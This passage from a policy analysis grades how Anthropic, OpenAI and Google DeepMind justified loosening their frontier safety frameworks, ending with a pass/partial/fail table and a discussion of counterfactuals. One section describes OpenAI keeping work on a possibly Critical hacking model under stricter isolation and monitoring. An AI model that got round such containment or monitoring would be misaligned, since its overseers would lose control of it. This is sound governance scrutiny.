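In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. It gave a specific reason, which was that the three-month interval led to rushed tests. It also disclosed that it had just missed a deadline by three days, which makes it less likely that it was hiding its motive. But if the three extra days improved the tests, as Anthropic said, that supports a grace period of a week or two rather than the three months it added.

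Anthropic could also have kept quick tests every three months and run the full set every six. The policy did limit the risk by requiring new tests whenever effective compute, a measure of the computing power and better methods used to build a model, grew fourfold. The explanation is partial because Anthropic did not say why it needed so much more time.

**Dangerous insiders (May 2025).** ASL-3, Anthropic's security standard for models that could help make biological weapons, had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. Shortly before activating the standard, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a foreign state. It called this a minor revision.

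Anthropic thought theft was an unlikely route to harm because the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and they were more likely to get one by tricking the filters. That is a real reason, but one thief could publish the model online, giving many people access without any filters. Anthropic also didn't say whether it could have met the old standard on time, or whether a less demanding measure, such as requiring two people to approve access, would have dealt with most of the risk. This explanation, too, only partly meets the draft duty.

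**New weapons (May 2026).** Anthropic rewrote its threshold for models that help develop new chemical or biological weapons. Under the February text, a model crossed the threshold by significantly helping an expert-backed team make a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. Under the new text, the model must be able to replace one of the few hundred leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit, but the weapon need only be about as destructive as COVID-19.

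The change therefore loosened the threshold in one way and tightened it in another. A model that helps a lot but can't replace a specialist might now fall below it. Anthropic's only explanation was that the new text would "better track the threat model of concern". That could be said of almost any change to a threshold, so it doesn't satisfy the draft duty.

**Faster research (July 2026).** Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its usual pace, but AI tools bring it back to normal. The tools have doubled the pace, but the model has not crossed Anthropic's revised threshold for automated research. Anthropic described this case in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and explained that it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway acceleration, whereas in this case the existing trend might simply continue.

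Someone could object that the slowdown might be temporary. If a chip shortage caused it, progress could speed up sharply when the shortage ended. A panel might find that objection persuasive, but it would have to accept Anthropic's explanation if the company answered the objection sensibly. Anthropic stated what the new text leaves out and why, which is enough to pass.

**Unredacted reports (July 2026).** This change also meets the draft duty. Anthropic narrowed access to complete Risk Reports but kept most of the protection, since the employees who lost access still get a version with minimal redactions. Its reason, that some of the contents were too sensitive for a growing company, fits the change, and it chose a narrower restriction than limiting the reports to executives. But Anthropic should have said how many employees lost access and who chooses the 200 or more who still see everything,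 because the policy relies on that group to object if the public version misleads.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which now has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium risk". OpenAI said it removed the low and medium levels because they were "not operationally involved" in its work. This explanation is hard to reconcile with a rule that used "medium" as the limit for release.

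OpenAI gave a better reason elsewhere in its change log. It had checked safeguards by repeating the capability tests on the protected model, a method it now considered flawed. Those tests could miss protections outside the model, such as user monitoring. The new approach may therefore be more accurate, but it replaces a score with the judgment of an internal group that advises OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI should have connected this reason to its removal of the limit and explained why it couldn't keep a limit in another form. Its explanation therefore only partly satisfies the draft duty.

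**Persuasion.** OpenAI also stopped tracking whether its models could become dangerously persuasive. It said persuasion did not meet its criteria, which cover harms such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would instead rely on measures such as investigating influence operations and banning the use of its tools for political campaigning.

Zvi found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He quoted the old threshold for Critical persuasion, which described a model that could get "almost anyone" to act on a belief. A model that powerful could plausibly cause enormous harm, and OpenAI did not explain which of its criteria such a model would fail. It had also just created a list of "research categories" for dangers that did not yet meet the criteria, but didn't say why persuasion was not on it. This is close to the mistake in the airbag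 case, but OpenAI did give a reason and described other measures, so it gets a partial rating.

OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California and EU requirements. The framework includes harmful manipulation among its risk categories.

**Nuclear and radiological weapons.** OpenAI moved these risks to its research list and explained why. Much of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, so the company can't fully test for this risk by itself, and a builder also needs nuclear material and specialized equipment. OpenAI said it would keep training its models to refuse dangerous requests and would consult the US government. These reasons apply less well to radiological weapons, but OpenAI addressed those weapons separately and kept both risks under study. This explanation passes the test in only one paragraph,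 and Anthropic could have written one too.

OpenAI's framework allows it to reduce its safeguards in an area where another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the reduction, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. These conditions make the clause narrower than Fortune suggested when it reported that OpenAI might release a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one.

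OpenAI sensibly argued that its safeguards prevent less harm once a similar model without safeguards is available. Anthropic's old exception could apply when a competitor was only about to reach a dangerous level, but OpenAI's clause applies only after the triggering event has happened, so OpenAI didn't need evidence about a particular rival when it adopted it.

The conditions still leave OpenAI a lot of room to weaken its safeguards. Suppose its safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse and the rival's stop 20%. OpenAI could reduce its own to 30% and still be more protective than the rival. Only the condition about overall risk might prevent that, and OpenAI itself would judge whether it met that condition. The explanation for adopting OpenAI's clause passes, but under the model clause each use of OpenAI's clause would be a new loosening that needed its own evidence.

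**Training a Critical model.** The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards for that level. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have Critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded. It had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It let some work on Astra continue under stricter isolation and monitoring. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold.

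OpenAI may have complied with its rule. In August it knew only that Astra might be Critical, and it had specified new security measures, which may have been all the rule required. But its August post did not mention the rule or explain how the continuing work was consistent with it. If the work was not consistent with the rule, OpenAI loosened its framework without changing the text. OpenAI would get a partial, because it described its new safeguards in detail but did not address the commitment.

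### Google DeepMind's new definitions

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024. In version 3.0, published in September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) "sharpened" the definitions of its critical capability levels, which trigger its strictest measures. It wanted the new definitions to identify the threats that most needed those measures, and said it would continue to apply some protections before a model reached a critical capability level.

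That is a reason for choosing some definition, but readers can't tell from it whether the new definitions cover less. Suppose the old definition covered a model that could help someone kill 100 people, and the new one covered only a model that could help kill 1,000. The company could truthfully call the new definition sharper. The panel would need examples of models or uses that only the old definitions covered, or a statement that there were none. The company's explanation therefore only partly meets the duty.

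The next version mainly tightened the framework. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes two changes from April 2026. The company added "tracked capability levels", which prompt it to assess and reduce a risk before a model reaches a critical level, and it raised its security standard for models that people could misuse. Under the model clause, both changes could have taken effect immediately. The new levels may also cover cases that the sharper definitions left out. Google DeepMind could have shown this by comparing all three versions.

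### The results

| Change | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, version 3.0** | | |
| Promise to pause | Partial | Plausible forecast with little evidence; other promises not discussed |
| Security against governments | Partial | The best evidence concerns a higher standard |
| Plans for later models | Partial | A reason, but no example |
| Lower threshold for automated research | Fail | No reason for removing it |
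| Nuclear, radiological and cyber risks | Fail | No reason |
| **Anthropic, smaller edits** | | |
| Testing every six months | Partial | The evidence supports a much shorter extension |
| Dangerous insiders | Partial | Specific argument, but it overlooks a thief who publishes the model |
| New weapons | Fail | The reason would fit almost any change |
| Faster research | Pass | Identifies the excluded case and explains it |
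| Unredacted reports | Pass | Specific reason, and most of the protection remains |
| **OpenAI** | | |
| "Medium" limit | Partial | The stated reason does not fit the limit's role |
| Persuasion | Partial | Ignores the old threshold and the research list |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Pass | Specific reasons, and research continues |
| Rivals' releases | Pass | Sensible reason with narrow conditions |
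| Training a Critical model | Partial, if it was a loosening | New safeguards described, but not how they met the rule |
| **Google DeepMind** | | |
| Sharpened definitions | Partial | Does not show what the new definitions leave out |

The totals are four passes, nine partials and three fails. They are a poor basis for ranking the companies. Anthropic has more entries because it revises its policy often and publishes detailed records, which also make its omissions easier to find.

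### Where two fair reviewers could differ

Reviewers would probably disagree most about forecasts. One reviewer could pass Anthropic's argument for dropping the promise to pause, because the competition is obvious and nobody can measure what a pause would do. Another could fail it, because the company removed its best-known commitment to deal with a situation that had not arisen. A panel could reduce the disagreement by asking the company what it expected to happen, how confident it was, and what would change its mind.

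Reviewers could also disagree about whether a new safeguard makes up for a lost one. Williams and Freund think that Anthropic's Risk Reports help make up for the loss of the promise to pause, and say that the reports may include some of the analysis that the affirmative case would have contained. Zvi thinks the new policy has almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. A reviewer who agreed with Williams and Freund might raise the score for the automated research threshold from a fail to a partial. The developer should have to say which new measure replaces which old one, so the panel can compare them.

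Some changes may not loosen a commitment. The new weapons threshold covers some models the old one didn't, so a reviewer might decide it is stricter overall. For a mixed change like this, it is safer to require the developer to explain the part that became weaker, since the developer can easily cite the stricter part in its defence.

Nobody could reasonably pass the removal of nuclear, radiological and cyber risks, because there is no explanation to interpret.

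### Whether anything would have turned out differently

Anthropic would probably still have dropped the promise to pause. It had spent a year preparing the new policy, and its main argument would have held up if it had been asked for more detail. But employees and officials would have learned of the change by December 21, 2025, more than two months before it took effect, and critics could have pressed for the less burdensome promises that Williams and Freund suggest.

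The company would also have had to give reasons for dropping nuclear, radiological and cyber risks. It might have kept one of these risks because it found the reasons for dropping it hard to write. Keeping it would have made little practical difference, since the company's separate compliance framework covers all three.

In some of the partial cases, the developer might have made a narrower change. OpenAI could have moved persuasion to its research list with almost no added burden. Anthropic might have settled for quick tests every three months and full ones every six.

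The timing rules would have had a larger effect on the insider exclusion. Anthropic published it on May 14, 2025, so under the clause it could not have taken effect before July 18. The company activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May and would have had to meet the old standard until July 18. If it could not, it would have had to delay the models that needed those safeguards or propose the change in March. Either might have been a heavy burden for a risk that Anthropic considered small, but the company would have had a strong reason to check earlier whether it could meet its own standard.

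OpenAI could have faced the most expensive delay. If the measures it had specified for Astra did not satisfy its halt rule, it would have had to stop all development of the model on August 7 or once it confirmed that the model was Critical. Even if it had proposed to relax the rule on August 7, the change could not have taken effect before October 11. The emergency exception would not have helped, because it does not cover product delays. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by publishing its standard for Critical safeguards before it had a model that needed them. It had written in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.
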